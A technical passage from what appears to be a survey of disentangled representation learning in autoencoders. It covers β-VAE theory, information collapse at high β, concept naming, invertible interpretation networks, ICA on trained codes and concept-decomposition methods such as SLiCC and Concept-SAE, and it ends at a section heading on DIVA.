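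Turning the axes by 45 degrees makes each dimension move the image by √((a² + b²)/2), and the lowest possible error becomes (a² + b²)σ₁σ₂. With a = 4 and b = 1, the error rises from 8σ₁σ₂ to 17σ₁σ₂. The original code can store colour precisely and size roughly, which works well because colour affects the image more, but the turned code has to store two mixtures of colour and size with equal precision. In the worked example of Rolínek and colleagues, whose two directions are not quite perpendicular, the same turn raises the error from 24.5 to 52.4.

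They prove that, with the KL term held fixed, the error from noise is lowest when the decoder is locally orthogonal, meaning that at each point the dimensions change the image in perpendicular directions. The proof assumes that the model uses each dimension precisely or not at all. In their β-VAE tests, the resulting approximation of the KL term stayed within 3% for at least 90% of training.

Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, express the same preference as a penalty on the log-likelihood. As the decoder's noise shrinks, the ELBO with the best encoder approaches log p(x) minus

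Σⱼ log ‖∂f/∂zⱼ‖ − log |det J|,

where f is the decoder and J the matrix of its derivatives. This quantity is zero when the columns of J are perpendicular and positive otherwise. For the turned code with a = 4 and b = 1 it is ln(17/8), or 0.75 nats for every input. The derivation requires a code with as many dimensions as the input, so for image models it is only a guide.

If a = b, both codes have the same error, so the error no longer favors either one. This probably happens with horizontal and vertical position, which received equal shares of the information in the dSprites test by Burgess and colleagues. The total correlation may still favor one code if the positions are uniformly distributed rather than Gaussian.

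Two experiments removed the restriction on the encoder's noise. When Rolínek and colleagues let a β-VAE's encoder output a full covariance matrix, its score on a variant of MIG fell from 0.33 to 0.12 on dSprites, close to a plain autoencoder's 0.09. The decoder also became almost as far from orthogonal as a random one. In 2026, Simon and colleagues replaced the encoder's Gaussian with a normalizing flow, which can represent much more complicated noise. MIG fell from 0.11 to 0.04 on dSprites and from 0.23 to 0.06 on Shapes3D. Four other measures also fell.

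Simon and colleagues also note that ordinary normalizing flows trained on images have the same pressure towards low total correlation as VAEs, but don't usually disentangle. They conclude that, to disentangle, VAEs need both independence over the whole dataset, which comes from the prior, and orthogonality around each input, which comes from the encoder. They call the second condition functional orthogonality and treat it as part of what makes something a factor. The flow experiment supports their conclusion, though a flexible encoder may also change training in other ways.

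By the same explanation, a β-VAE should fail when two concepts change the same pixels in similar ways. Their directions aren't perpendicular, so the best code for the loss will mix them. If two factors have equal effects, the loss doesn't determine the axes. A different prior can help in that case. Mathieu and colleagues obtained better scores on dSprites by giving the dimensions unequal variances or heavier tails, so that rotating the code changes the loss. Another option is to penalize the absolute size of the decoder's derivatives, which favours dimensions that each affect few pixels. Rhodes and Lee found in 2021 that this helps determine the axes, and *Mechanistic Independence* gives a theoretical reason for it.

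### When a larger β erases the code

As β increases, disentanglement scores typically rise to a peak and then fall. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (Vu, Wan and Wei, 2026) studies the fall in a model simple enough to solve. Independent Gaussian factors v produce an input x = Γv + noise. The encoder computes z = Bx + w, and the decoder computes x̂ = Az + u, where w and u are Gaussian noise. Training adjusts the matrices A and B and the covariance matrices of w and u.

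Their theorem states that for any β above 1, repeatedly applying the conditions for an optimum drives A and B to zero. The proof follows B through n updates. If S is the covariance matrix of the encoder's noise w, then

Bₜ₊ₙ = β⁻ⁿ Sₜ₊ₙ Sₜ⁻¹ Bₜ.

S never exceeds the identity matrix, so after n updates the size of B is at most a constant times β⁻ⁿ. With β = 2, ten updates shrink this bound by a factor of 1,024. In the end, the code is pure noise from the prior, the decoder's output doesn't depend on it, and it contains no information about the factors.

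MIG then falls to zero, as does SAP, a score by Kumar and colleagues based on the gap between how well the two best dimensions predict a factor. But total correlation looks perfect, because the dimensions of pure noise are independent. Kim and Mnih therefore note that a low total correlation is meaningful only if the code still carries information.

Vu and colleagues confirmed the collapse in simulations with 100 inputs, ten latent dimensions and five factors, running 50 trials per setting. Repeating the optimum conditions and training by gradient descent both gave scores of zero when β was above 1.

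The proposed remedy, the λβ-VAE, adds λ times the expected squared reconstruction error to the loss. If Σ is the covariance of the decoder's noise, this changes Σ⁻¹/β in the encoder's update to (Σ⁻¹ + 2λI)/β. Accurate reconstruction therefore keeps some weight even if the learned noise grows. In the simulations, a positive λ preserved information about the factors at β = 32.

Vu and colleagues tested a convolutional VAE with 15 latent dimensions on images from dSprites, Shapes3D and the real photographs of MPI3D, using ten seeds. They trained β-VAEs for 150,000 steps with eight values of β from 1 to 256, then continued for 50,000 steps with values of λ from 0 to 32. Without λ, the SAP and MIG scores peaked at intermediate β and declined at high β on all three datasets. The decline was more gradual than in the linear model and strongest on MPI3D. Adding λ at high β improved the reconstructions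 and both scores.

It is harder to say how much of this gain is new. For a Gaussian decoder with fixed noise variance s², adding the λ term is equivalent to lowering β to β/(1 + 2λs²). With s² = ½ and λ = 4, for example, β = 20 acts like β = 4. The equivalence isn't exact for the image tests, which used a Bernoulli decoder that predicts a probability for each pixel. But the extra term still rewards reconstruction relative to the KL term, so the most important comparison is with a β-VAE trained at a lower β. Vu and colleagues also acknowledge that keeping information in the code doesn't make its dimensions match the true factors.

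### Why the best β can still be above 1

The theorem seems to rule out any β above 1, yet the β-VAEs in the same paper scored best in that range. The difference comes from the decoder. A decoder that can reproduce the full distribution of x given z has an expected reconstruction loss of h(x) − I(x; z), where h(x) is the entropy of the data. Adding β times the average KL term gives

loss = h(x) + (β − 1) I(x; z) + β KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

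The entropy is fixed, so for any β above 1 the loss is lowest when the code contains no information. The decoder in the linear model is this flexible because it learns a full covariance matrix for its noise. When the code collapses, this matrix equals the covariance matrix of the data, so the noise reproduces every relation between pixels without the code.

Ordinary image decoders treat pixels as independent once the code is known. Without a code, such a decoder can only predict an average for each pixel. Encoding the object's position improves the predictions for many pixels at once, which can reduce the reconstruction loss by several times as much as it increases the KL term.

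With a linear decoder and fixed noise variance s², a β-VAE loses information gradually as β increases. It keeps a direction in the data only if the variance v along that direction is greater than βs², and it stores ½ ln(v/(βs²)) nats about it. With s² = 1 and three directions of variance 100, 10 and 2, the code holds 2.30, 1.15 and 0.35 nats at β = 1, and 1.61, 0.46 and 0 nats at β = 4. It loses the direction with variance 100 only when β reaches 100.

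The learned noise explains the sudden collapse, but only because it has a full covariance matrix. A single learned variance shared by all pixels wouldn't cause it. For example, if 100 pixels have variance 100 along one direction and variance 1 along each of the other 99, then at β = 2 a decoder with one learned variance reaches a loss about 30 nats lower with a one-dimensional code than with no code.

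This explains why the code survives above β = 1, but not why its scores improve. Kim and Mnih attribute the peak in scores to a tradeoff. A larger β penalizes dependence between dimensions, but it also removes information needed to tell the factors apart. On the spot images, the higher β reduced four overlapping dimensions to two, which suggests a further benefit. However, Mathieu and colleagues saw no gain on dSprites from raising β with the standard prior.

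With fixed noise, only the product βs² matters, so the best β also depends on how the reconstruction loss is scaled. Kumar and colleagues mention published values from 4 to 250. A β copied from another paper is therefore of little use unless the loss, image size and decoder are the same. It is safer to train with several values and record each dimension's KL term, which shows when a dimension drops out.

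### Naming dimensions by inspection and with a few labels

Before naming the dimensions, one sets aside those with an average KL term near zero, because they carry no information. For each of the others, one runs latent traversals from several starting images, varying the dimension's value from, for instance, −3 to 3. If only the object's size changes each time, "size" is a reasonable name.

The choice of starting images affects how a traversal looks. In the 45-degree code, a traversal could look like a change of size if the object's colour is hard to see. Chen and colleagues found that some dimensions for face images showed an attribute in only one direction of the traversal. Kim and Mnih consider traversals useful for spotting failures but too subjective and slow for comparing methods, because a comparison would require looking at many images, seeds and stages of training. But traversals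 may be the only option when a dataset has no known factors.

A few labelled examples make the choice less subjective. We can encode them and estimate how much information each dimension has about each concept. Correlation is simpler to estimate but can miss concepts, such as hue, that don't rise steadily along a dimension. A concept's name goes to the most informative dimension if it is clearly more informative than the second. In the 45-degree code, the two dimensions are equally informative, so neither should get the name.

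Assigning names one to one, as Vu and colleagues do in one of their scores, prevents two concepts from being matched to the same dimension, but it can produce misleading names. Suppose z₁ has 1.2 nats of information about colour and 0.9 about size, while z₂ has 1.0 and 0.1. Maximising the total information means naming z₂ "colour" and z₁ "size", even though z₁ has more information about colour than about size. Changing z₁ to make an object larger would probably change its colour too.

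With a small sample, an unrelated dimension can also appear to match a concept by chance. With 100 labels, the correlation between the two has a standard error of about 0.1, so the largest of ten such correlations will be close to 0.2. It's therefore best to choose the names using some of the labels and check them on the rest.

### Learning a map from factors to concepts: CoLiDR

Many useful concepts don't correspond to one dimension even in a well-separated code. *CoLiDR* gives the example of "black hair" and "blonde hair" in CelebA. If each had its own independent dimension, the code would treat two photographs of the same hairstyle in different colours as unrelated. It makes more sense to have dimensions for colour and style and to combine them. CoLiDR does this in five steps:

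1. A β-VAE encodes the image into 64 dimensions for the synthetic datasets or 512 for photographs.
2. A separate small network transforms each dimension, and a penalty pushes most of the results towards zero.
3. One linear layer combines these values into concept scores. Human labels supervise some of the scores, and others remain free for concepts that nobody labelled.
4. A second set of networks maps the scores back to the latent code. A consistency loss penalizes the difference from the original code.
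5. A linear classifier predicts the label of a task from the labelled concepts alone.

CoLiDR trains all its parts together, so the labels influence the code as well as the names of its dimensions. To name the dimensions of a β-VAE that is already trained, one could keep the encoder fixed and train only the map.

On dSprites, Shapes3D and CelebA, CoLiDR's concept errors were 0.069, 0.0910 and 0.0375. A concept bottleneck model, which predicts concepts and then a task but has no disentangling loss, had almost the same errors, at 0.068, 0.0910 and 0.0378. CoLiDR did worse on AWA2, which has 37,322 animal photographs and 85 yes-or-no concepts. Its concept error there was 0.36, against 0.33 for the bottleneck model and 0.44 for GlanceNets. The photographs are neither cropped nor centred, and the β-VAE separated their factors poorly.

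Low concept error doesn't show that the dimensions are separate, because a linear layer can recover colour perfectly even from the 45-degree code. CoLiDR also provides somewhat more informative evidence by finding the two most important dimensions for each concept and mapping the parts of the image that affect them. On CelebA, these regions had an overlap score of 0.63 with the correct ones, compared with 0.24 for the bottleneck model. This suggests that the dimensions used for "wavy hair" respond to the hair, but they could still mix its style with its colour.

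When the researchers replaced wrongly predicted concepts with the correct values, many wrong task predictions became right, especially on datasets with few concepts. This helps find errors in the classifier, but it doesn't test the latent code, because the classifier receives the concept scores directly.

### Dimensions that match no concept

Some dimensions should remain unnamed. A dimension may hold real information that isn't on the user's list, in which case it belongs in the residual component. If several dimensions share one concept, as the four position dimensions of the ordinary VAE did, they need a common name and should change together.

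A concept can also lack a dimension. Kim and Mnih show a β-VAE, trained on dSprites, that encoded position and scale in three dimensions but left out rotation. No map or set of labels can recover rotation from that code, so the only remedy is to retrain with a lower β, or with a method that doesn't increase the penalty on information in the code.

When dimensions mix concepts, the code still contains information about each concept. Suppose z₁ and z₂ each combine colour and size, so neither can be named after just one of them, but shifting both by the same amount changes only the colour. Colour then corresponds to a direction in the code, and a further transformation can turn that direction into a dimension of its own.

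## Re-expressing the code of an autoencoder that is already trained

We can learn such a transformation from the codes alone and leave the encoder and decoder as they are. This helps when the autoencoder took a lot of compute to train or when other software already depends on it. Two users can also split the same code using different lists of concepts.

A rotation is enough to separate the factors in the 45-degree code, but no rotation can separate factors that are mixed along curves, as they may be in real codes. The methods below differ mainly in how flexible a transformation they allow and in what they use to choose it.

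### The invertible interpretation network

Esser and colleagues put an invertible network, T, between a trained encoder and its decoder. T turns the code z into a new vector of the same length, which they divide into one component for each concept and a residual component. To edit an image, they compute T(z), change a component, apply the inverse of T and decode the result with the original decoder. Without an edit, the inverse returns exactly z, so the reconstructions are as good as before.

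T has to be invertible whatever its weights are. It gets this property from coupling layers, which split their input into halves h₁ and h₂ and compute

h₁′ = h₁ · s₁(h₂) + t₁(h₂), h₂′ = h₂ · s₂(h₁′) + t₂(h₁′).

The functions s₁, t₁, s₂ and t₂ are ordinary neural networks and do not need to be invertible. Suppose h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 2, and the first two networks output s₁ = 2 and t₁ = 1 for the input 2. Then h₁′ = 2 · 3 + 1 = 7. If the other two networks output s₂ = 0.5 and t₂ = −1 for the input 7, then h₂′ = 0.5 · 2 − 1 = 0. To recover the original values, one feeds 7 into the second pair of networks again, which gives h₂ = (0 + 1)/0.5 = 2, and then feeds 2 into the first pair, which gives h₁ = (7 − 1)/2 = 3. For a 64-dimensional code, T stacks 12 such layers, with a rescaling and a fixed shuffle of the dimensions between them.

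### The pair loss

The concepts come from pairs of images that share a property, such as two pictures of the same digit in different colours and handwriting. Let a and b be the transformed codes of the two images, F the component for the shared concept, and ρ the correlation that F should have between them. The loss for one pair is

Σₖ ‖aₖ‖² − log |det T′(zᵃ)| + Σₖ≠F ‖bₖ‖² − log |det T′(zᵇ)| + ‖b_F − ρa_F‖² / (1 − ρ²).

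- The first sum pulls every component of the first image towards zero, as a standard normal prior would.
- The two log-determinant terms penalize T for shrinking the codes. Without them, T could make every square tiny by mapping all codes close to zero.
- The second sum treats the other components of the second image in the same way, with no reference to the first image. The model therefore assumes that these components are unrelated within the pair.
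- The last term, the pair term, predicts the shared component of the second image from that of the first.

Together these terms are the negative log-likelihood of the pair, except that the squares lack their usual factor of ½. Omitting it affects only the scale of the components.

Esser and colleagues set ρ to 0.9 instead of 1 to allow for some badly matched pairs. If one dimension of the shared component is 1.0 in the first image and 0.8 in the second, the pair term is (0.8 − 0.9)²/0.19, or about 0.05. If the values are 1.0 and −1.0, it is (−1.0 − 0.9)²/0.19 = 19. In any other component, the term for a value of −1.0 in the second image would be only 1.

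The same arithmetic explains why colour stays out of the digit component. In pairs that share only the digit, the two colours are unrelated. If colour occupied a dimension of the digit component, with standard normal values, the pair term for that dimension would average 1.81/0.19, about 9.5. In the colour component or the residual, the corresponding term would average 1. This separation works only if the pairs vary in colour.

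Rotating the dimensions within one component doesn't change the loss, so we can interpret the digit component as a whole but not its individual dimensions.

### How large each component should be

Because T can't discard information, a component that is too small or too large for its concept causes leakage. Esser and colleagues therefore choose the sizes before training T. For each dimension of the original code, they compute the correlation between the two images of a pair, and combine these correlations into a score s for each concept. The residual gets the highest possible score. Each component's share of the dimensions is proportional to eˢ.

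The printed formula defines the score as the sum of the correlations over all dimensions. With 64 dimensions, the residual would score 64, and a concept would get almost no dimensions unless its correlations were nearly perfect. The published sizes instead fit a score that averages the correlations, which gives the residual a score of 1. For the autoencoder trained on coloured digits, average correlations of about 0.05 for the digit and 0.5 for the colour would give the published 12 and 19 dimensions out of 64. For pairs drawn at random from the same class, this correlation is the share of a dimension's variance that the class explains. So colour explains about half of the variance in a typical dimension of this code, and the digit explains about 5%.

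The sizes are only a rough guide to how many dimensions a concept needs. With colour's correlation at 0.5, the formula would give 11 dimensions even to a concept with a correlation of zero, and the digit got only 12. Comparing two networks is more informative. In the digit classifier, the digit's 22 dimensions correspond to an average correlation of about 0.7, while colour's 11 correspond to almost no correlation.

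### Defining a concept with two sketches

For some concepts, no collection of pairs exists. In these cases, Esser and colleagues let the user draw two sketches that differ in the concept, such as one with round curves and one with angular ones. A style-transfer network, which redraws a photograph in the style of another picture, then makes two versions of every training image, one in the style of each sketch. The original and its two versions form pairs that differ in roundness but show the same animal in the same pose. Esser and colleagues therefore reverse the loss for these pairs, so that every component except the one for roundness should be correlated.

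Defining a concept with two sketches takes far less work than labelling thousands of images, but it only suits concepts that a change of style can produce. They can define how round an outline is, but probably not age or the direction of someone's gaze. The sketches may also differ in ways the user didn't intend, such as line thickness, and the component would then include that difference too.

When Esser and colleagues studied an animal classifier, changing the roundness component often changed the predicted animal, while changing the greyscale component did not.

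### The swap results

For autoencoders, the main evidence comes from swap tests. On photographs of animal faces, Esser and colleagues combined the animal component of one image with the residual component of another. The decoded pictures showed the first image's kind of animal looking the same way as the animal in the second. On fashion photographs, the same procedure showed one person's clothes in another person's pose. On coloured digits, they swapped the digit, colour and residual components in turn, and each swap changed the matching property.

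These results are more convincing than evidence that a labelled dimension predicts the animal, because the decoder had to generate images from the edited codes. But readers can judge them only by eye, from a few dozen pictures. Nobody counted how often a swap changed the right property or left the others unchanged. The coloured digits would have allowed this, since a classifier can identify the digit and the colour in each decoded image.

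Esser and colleagues randomly varied the colour component of the digit classifier and found that the predicted digit rarely changed, whereas varying the digit component often changed it. That network's colour component therefore seems to hold little information about the digit.

### Training without pairs

T can also train on single images. The loss then consists of the squares and the log-determinant for one code, and it pushes the transformed codes towards a standard normal distribution. Esser and colleagues suggest that users can find meanings for the independent dimensions afterwards. However, as with the VAE's standard normal prior, rotating the codes doesn't change the loss, so the loss is the same for the true axes and the 45-degree ones.

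This version is better suited to generating images. Drawing random normal vectors, applying the inverse of T and decoding the results gave a Fréchet inception distance of 20.2 on CelebA, compared with 44.4 for a method built from two VAEs. This score compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Points along straight lines in the new space also decoded to plausible faces, while points along straight lines in the original code gave ghostly double images. Neither result depends on the directions of the axes.

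To edit an attribute in this version, Esser and colleagues averaged the codes of faces with the attribute and those of faces without it, then moved along the difference between the two averages. Moving towards more beard also changed the person's gender in three of the four examples they show. They attribute this to the strong correlation between beards and gender in the data. The average difference includes everything that differs between bearded and beardless faces, so a better transformation of the code wouldn't have removed the problem.

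### Independent component analysis on a plain autoencoder

A linear transformation has far fewer ways to go wrong than a 12-layer network, and it needs no labels if the factors are independent and not Gaussian. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* proposes the following recipe:

1. Train an ordinary autoencoder, with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) as the only regularisation.
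2. Encode the data and subtract the average code.
3. Whiten the codes, which means applying a linear map that gives every dimension variance 1 and removes all correlations.
4. Rotate the whitened codes so that each coordinate is as far from Gaussian as possible. This step is independent component analysis (ICA).

Every step after the first is linear and can be undone, so the original decoder still works.

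The rotation in step 4 relies on the fact that a mixture of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. Take colour and size again, both uniform between −√3 and √3. The average fourth power of each is 1.8, and for a Gaussian with the same variance it is 3. If we turn the axes by an angle θ, the average fourth power of each coordinate becomes 1.8 + 2.4 cos²θ sin²θ. It rises to 2.4 at 45 degrees and returns to 1.8 only where the axes again match colour and size. ICA can therefore find the right angle by moving this number as far from 3 as possible. (Practical versions often use a smoother measure than the fourth power, because a few extreme values can distort it.)

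If colour and size are Gaussian, rotation leaves their distribution unchanged, and the average fourth power is 3 at every angle. ICA will still return an angle, but it will depend on the starting point and on random variation in the sample. A single Gaussian factor causes no problem, because the other factors determine its direction.

Correlated concepts cause a different problem, because whitening forces all correlations between dimensions to zero. In the example of 1,000 portraits, hair length and gender had a correlation of 0.8. Two uncorrelated dimensions can match these concepts with an average correlation of at most 0.89, and at that maximum each dimension also has a correlation of 0.45 with the other concept. The supervised version of T has the same problem because it also assumes independent components.

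### When a linear step is enough

ICA can correct only linear mixing, so the recipe needs some reason to expect that the autoencoder has already removed any nonlinear mixing. The researchers find that reason in decoders that nearly preserve distances, meaning that equal steps in the code change the image by about equal amounts, whatever their starting point or direction.

Suppose two training runs give autoencoders with identical outputs. Each image's code in the first autoencoder then corresponds to the point that the second decoder maps to the same output, which gives a map from one code to the other. If both decoders preserve distances exactly, so does this map, so it must be a rotation, a reflection, a shift or a combination of these. If the decoders preserve distances only approximately, such a transformation still matches the two codes with limited error, a property the paper calls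 near-identifiability. ICA then leaves only the order and signs of the dimensions undetermined.

This makes the code consistent between runs. To show that the code matches the true factors, the paper further assumes that the process that produced the images also nearly preserves distances, that its factors are independent and non-Gaussian, and that the autoencoder reconstructs its input perfectly. The same argument then applies to the learned code and the true factors.

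The bound on the error is too loose to use directly. If the decoder stretches or shrinks local distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the bound is c√(2L + L²) times the diameter of the code, where c depends on the number of dimensions. For three dimensions, c is about 18.8, so an error of only 1% in the decoder gives a bound of 2.7 diameters, even though no two codes can be more than one diameter apart. A decoder for real images is unlikely to come close to preserving distances this well. For example, a square that is four times as wide changes four times as many pixels when it moves, so the same step in position moves the image about twice as far in Euclidean distance.

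The theory is more useful for predicting that codes agree better when decoders distort distances less. This held when the researchers varied a setting that controls the distortion in pairs of autoencoders trained on handwritten digits. In four pairs of separately trained large models, ICA, which used no matching examples, removed between 25% and 59% of the mismatch that the best possible rotation could remove.

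### ICA compared with disentangling autoencoders

The researchers compared the recipe with β-VAE, β-TCVAE and BioAE, an autoencoder with penalties modelled on constraints in biological neurons. They used Shapes3D, the real photographs of MPI3D, and two sets of rendered rooms, Falcor3D and Isaac3D. They scored each method with InfoMEC, a set of three measures that run from 0 to 1. Modularity is high if each dimension encodes only one factor, explicitness is high if the code captures the factors fully, and compactness is high if each factor is in only one dimension.

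| Method | Modularity (mean) | Explicitness (mean) | Compactness (mean) | Modularity: Shapes3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| BioAE | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
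| Plain autoencoder + ICA | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

Rotating the code raised average modularity from 0.39 to 0.65, above all three specialised methods. Much of the apparent entanglement in a plain autoencoder therefore seems to come from a poor choice of axes. Compactness stayed lower than for the two VAEs, meaning that a single factor was more often spread over several dimensions. Someone who wants one component per concept would have to group these dimensions.

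ICA clearly beats the specialised methods only on Shapes3D, where the fuller results give it a score of 0.78 (standard error 0.02), compared with 0.61 (standard error 0.03) for β-TCVAE. On Isaac3D, ICA leads BioAE by 0.01, but ICA's standard error is 0.17. On the MPI3D photographs, ICA barely improves on the plain autoencoder. The baseline scores come from an earlier paper by Hsu and others and average five runs, while the new results average three. The researchers followed the earlier protocol and used the known factors to choose the training settings, so these are best-case results for every method.

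Two methods that restrict each latent dimension to a limited set of values did even better than ICA on all four datasets. One of them, QLAE, had a modularity of 0.95 on Shapes3D and 0.61 on MPI3D. However, both methods have to be trained from scratch, while ICA works on an autoencoder that is already trained.

The benchmark also left out the recipe's whitening step. Each code had twice as many dimensions as there were factors, so some dimensions were almost constant. Whitening would have scaled their noise up to the same variance as the real factors. For any code with unused dimensions, removing them before whitening or skipping whitening avoids this problem.

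### Cell images

The researchers also tried ICA on OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. A masked autoencoder learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. Biologists use such images to see what happens when they disable a gene, but the images also vary with the laboratory, the microscope and the plate that held the cells. These technical differences, called batch effects, can hide the biological ones.

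The test measured how well a classifier could distinguish cells with a disabled gene from untreated cells on plates not used to train it. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen treated image above an untreated one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the gene EIF3H, the score was 0.682 with the original code, 0.724 after whitening and 0.749 after whitening and ICA. Scores rose in the same order for all six genes, though for PLK1 only from 0.803 to 0.815.

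A random rotation of the whitened code contains the same information as the ICA version, but it never did as well. The axes matter here because the classifier consists of decision trees, which split on one dimension at a time. ICA also concentrated the useful information. With ICA, the quarter of dimensions that mattered most for the classifier scored 39% higher than the rest, compared with 16% for the original code and 29% for the random rotation.

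The paper interprets this as a separation of biology from batch effects. The evidence is indirect because nobody measured how well the important dimensions predict the plate. The dimensions also have no names yet, and a biologist would have to work out what each one tracks.

### Splitting an embedding into a sum

T and ICA give each concept its own dimensions. Another group of methods writes the whole code as a sum of vectors, one for each concept. Researchers have mostly applied these methods to embeddings and hidden layers of image-recognition networks, but the same mathematics applies to an autoencoder's code.

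Li, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)*, learn a group of vectors, called atoms, for each label, such as "animal" or "vehicle". They approximate an embedding x as

x ≈ B₁α₁ + B₂α₂ + … + B_Sα_S,

where the columns of Bⱼ are the atoms for label j and αⱼ holds their weights. No weight can be negative, and during training αⱼ must be zero if the image doesn't have label j. The atoms for "animal" therefore have to explain what images with animals have in common and how they differ. In a second version, a one-layer encoder computes the weights directly and a linear decoder adds up the atoms.

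Li and colleagues tested the components by searching for images. Given a photograph of a dog in a street, a search with the "animal" component should find other animals, preferably dogs. They used MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with 12 broad labels and embeddings from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. For the broad labels, the precision of the top 20 results rose from 0.794 with the whole embedding to 0.975 with the component. For finer labels such as "dog", which were not used in training, it rose from 0.694 to 0.810, so the component keeps differences within a concept that a simple yes-or-no score would lose. Allowing negative weights reduced the precision for finer labels to 0.664, below the 0.694 for the whole embedding.

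However, a component can give good search results without being clean. The dictionary version can compute the animal component by fitting either the animal atoms alone or the atoms of all the labels present at once. Fitting the animal atoms alone lets the component absorb content it shares with other concepts, but it still gave better results for fine labels on MS COCO (0.785 against 0.739). This may be because, in ordinary photographs, the street around a dog helps to find similar dogs. Fitting all the atoms at once worked better on images pasted together from separate pictures (0.721 against 0.658).

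SLiCC has no residual component, so content without a label, such as the lighting, ends up in the atoms of whichever labels are present or in the approximation error. Li and colleagues delete a concept by subtracting its component from the original embedding instead of adding up the other components, so the result keeps whatever the atoms failed to capture.

Concept-SAE does include a place for the rest. It builds on the sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs another network's internal activity from a list of features, with a penalty that keeps most of them at zero for any one input. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-SAE*, train it in stages:

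1. A vision-language model decides whether each named concept, such as "beard", is in the image, and a segmentation model marks where.
2. An encoder learns to predict this presence score and this mask from the activity of the network under study.
3. With that encoder frozen, a decoder learns to rebuild as much of the activity as it can from the scores and masks.
4. With both frozen, a set of 36 free features learns to supply what is still missing.

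This order means that the named concepts explain the activity first. On celebrity photographs, where all the named concepts were parts of the face, the error from using the named concepts alone was 1.4 to 1.5 times as large in the background as in the face. For an earlier method that gives each concept a vector but no mask, the two errors were about equal. The named concepts therefore stay mostly within the face, as they should.

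It is less clear whether the free features exclude information about the named concepts. Ding and colleagues describe the two parts as orthogonal, but no term in their losses enforces this, and they didn't test whether a beard can be detected from the free features. Some leakage seems unavoidable, because a presence score and a mask don't record a beard's colour. If the network's activity depends on that colour, the free features have to encode it.

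### Why different seeds give different concepts

Free features can also vary between training runs. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* cites two studies from 2025 in which the same sparse autoencoder, trained on the same data, found very different concepts when only the random seed changed. The same edit to a concept therefore affects the network differently from run to run.

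In this framework, this is a missing guarantee, not a fault in training. Any extraction method is a guess about how the data arose, made up of a distribution of concepts and a rule that turns concepts into observed features. Two guesses can fit the data equally well and still assign different concepts to the same observation. Suppose half of the observations are u and half are v. In one explanation, concepts c and d are equally common, c always produces u, and d always produces v. In another, concept a occurs three quarters of the time and produces u two thirds of the time and v otherwise, while concept b occurs the remaining quarter of the time and always produces v. Both predict the same data. But when v is observed, the concept is certainly d under the first explanation and equally likely to be a or b under the second.

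The paper's main theorem determines whether the concepts are unique by comparing two sets of transformations. One set contains the changes to the concepts that keep their distribution within the assumed family. The other contains the changes that a different rule of the assumed kind could compensate for. The concepts are unique except for changes that belong to both sets. For ICA, the rule is linear, so the second set contains only linear maps. Among these, only reordering and rescaling keep non-Gaussian factors independent, so the overlap is harmless. For Gaussian factors, the overlap also contains every rotation. When T trains without pairs, the rule can be almost any invertible function, so the overlap is even larger.

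Labels and pairs reduce the overlap only for the concepts they define. Rotating the residual component of T does not change the loss, and the free features of Concept-SAE are not constrained to have a particular meaning. Anyone who wants to name a dimension in the unsupervised part of a code should therefore train with several seeds and check whether the same dimension reappears.

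## Building one read-out encoder for each concept

Giving each named concept its own read-out encoder settles where that concept will go before training. Otherwise, finding out after training which dimension holds which concept takes inspection, labels or several seeds. A single decoder reconstructs the input from all the components. Most designs add one more encoder for the residual component.

Papers use many names for this architecture. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a "k-concept autoencoder", in which k "concept probes" each map a shared latent space to their own space, and a decoder maps their joined outputs back to the shared space. In the paper, the probes take the hidden layer of a trained classifier as input and the decoder rebuilds that layer, but the definition also fits an image autoencoder's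 code. The paper distinguishes a component, which can be a vector, from its activation, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the concept is present.

*Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) builds on EncDiff, whose single "condition encoder" outputs K "concept tokens". These tokens guide a diffusion model (a network that generates images by removing noise step by step) in rebuilding the input. *Omni-Attribute* (2025) has an "attribute encoder" that receives the name of the attribute to extract. In *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations* (2025), a "disentanglement encoder" computes the residual component, and a decoder rebuilds a hidden code from that residual and the concept components.

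### Two wirings

Read-out encoders can connect to the input in two basic ways. Parallel encoders each receive the raw input, so the component for concept i is zᵢ = Eᵢ(x). In the shared-code design, a large encoder F first computes one entangled code h = F(x), and a small network for each concept then computes zᵢ = Pᵢ(h).

Parallel encoders have separate layers, so they influence one another only through the decoder and any loss that compares their outputs. If the read-outs shared an encoder, every concept's loss would change the same weights, and a change that helps the colour read-out might hurt the shape read-out. A user can also run one parallel encoder without the others, for example to classify an image without computing its style.

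Shared-code read-outs need much less compute and can be added to an existing autoencoder. However, they can't recover a factor that the shared code omits, such as rotation in one β-VAE trained on dSprites, unless training also changes the shared encoder.

### One training step

A training step is nearly the same for both wirings:

1. Take a batch of inputs x with their supervision, such as concept labels y or pairs.
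2. Encode. With a shared code, compute h = F(x). With parallel encoders, set h = x.
3. Read out. Compute zᵢ = Pᵢ(h) for every concept i, and the residual component r = R(h).
4. Join. Concatenate the components, or add them up, to form z.
5. Decode. Compute x̂ = D(z).
6. Sum the losses: L = L_rec(x, x̂) + Σᵢ λᵢ L_concept(zᵢ, yᵢ) + μ L_sep(z₁, …, z_k, r).
7. Compute the gradients of L and update every network that isn't frozen.

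L_rec makes the components together hold enough information to rebuild the input. L_concept ties each component to its concept, and L_sep penalizes overlap between components. A variational version samples each component from a distribution in step 3 and adds one KL term per component to the sum.

### DIVA: one encoder each for domain, class and the rest

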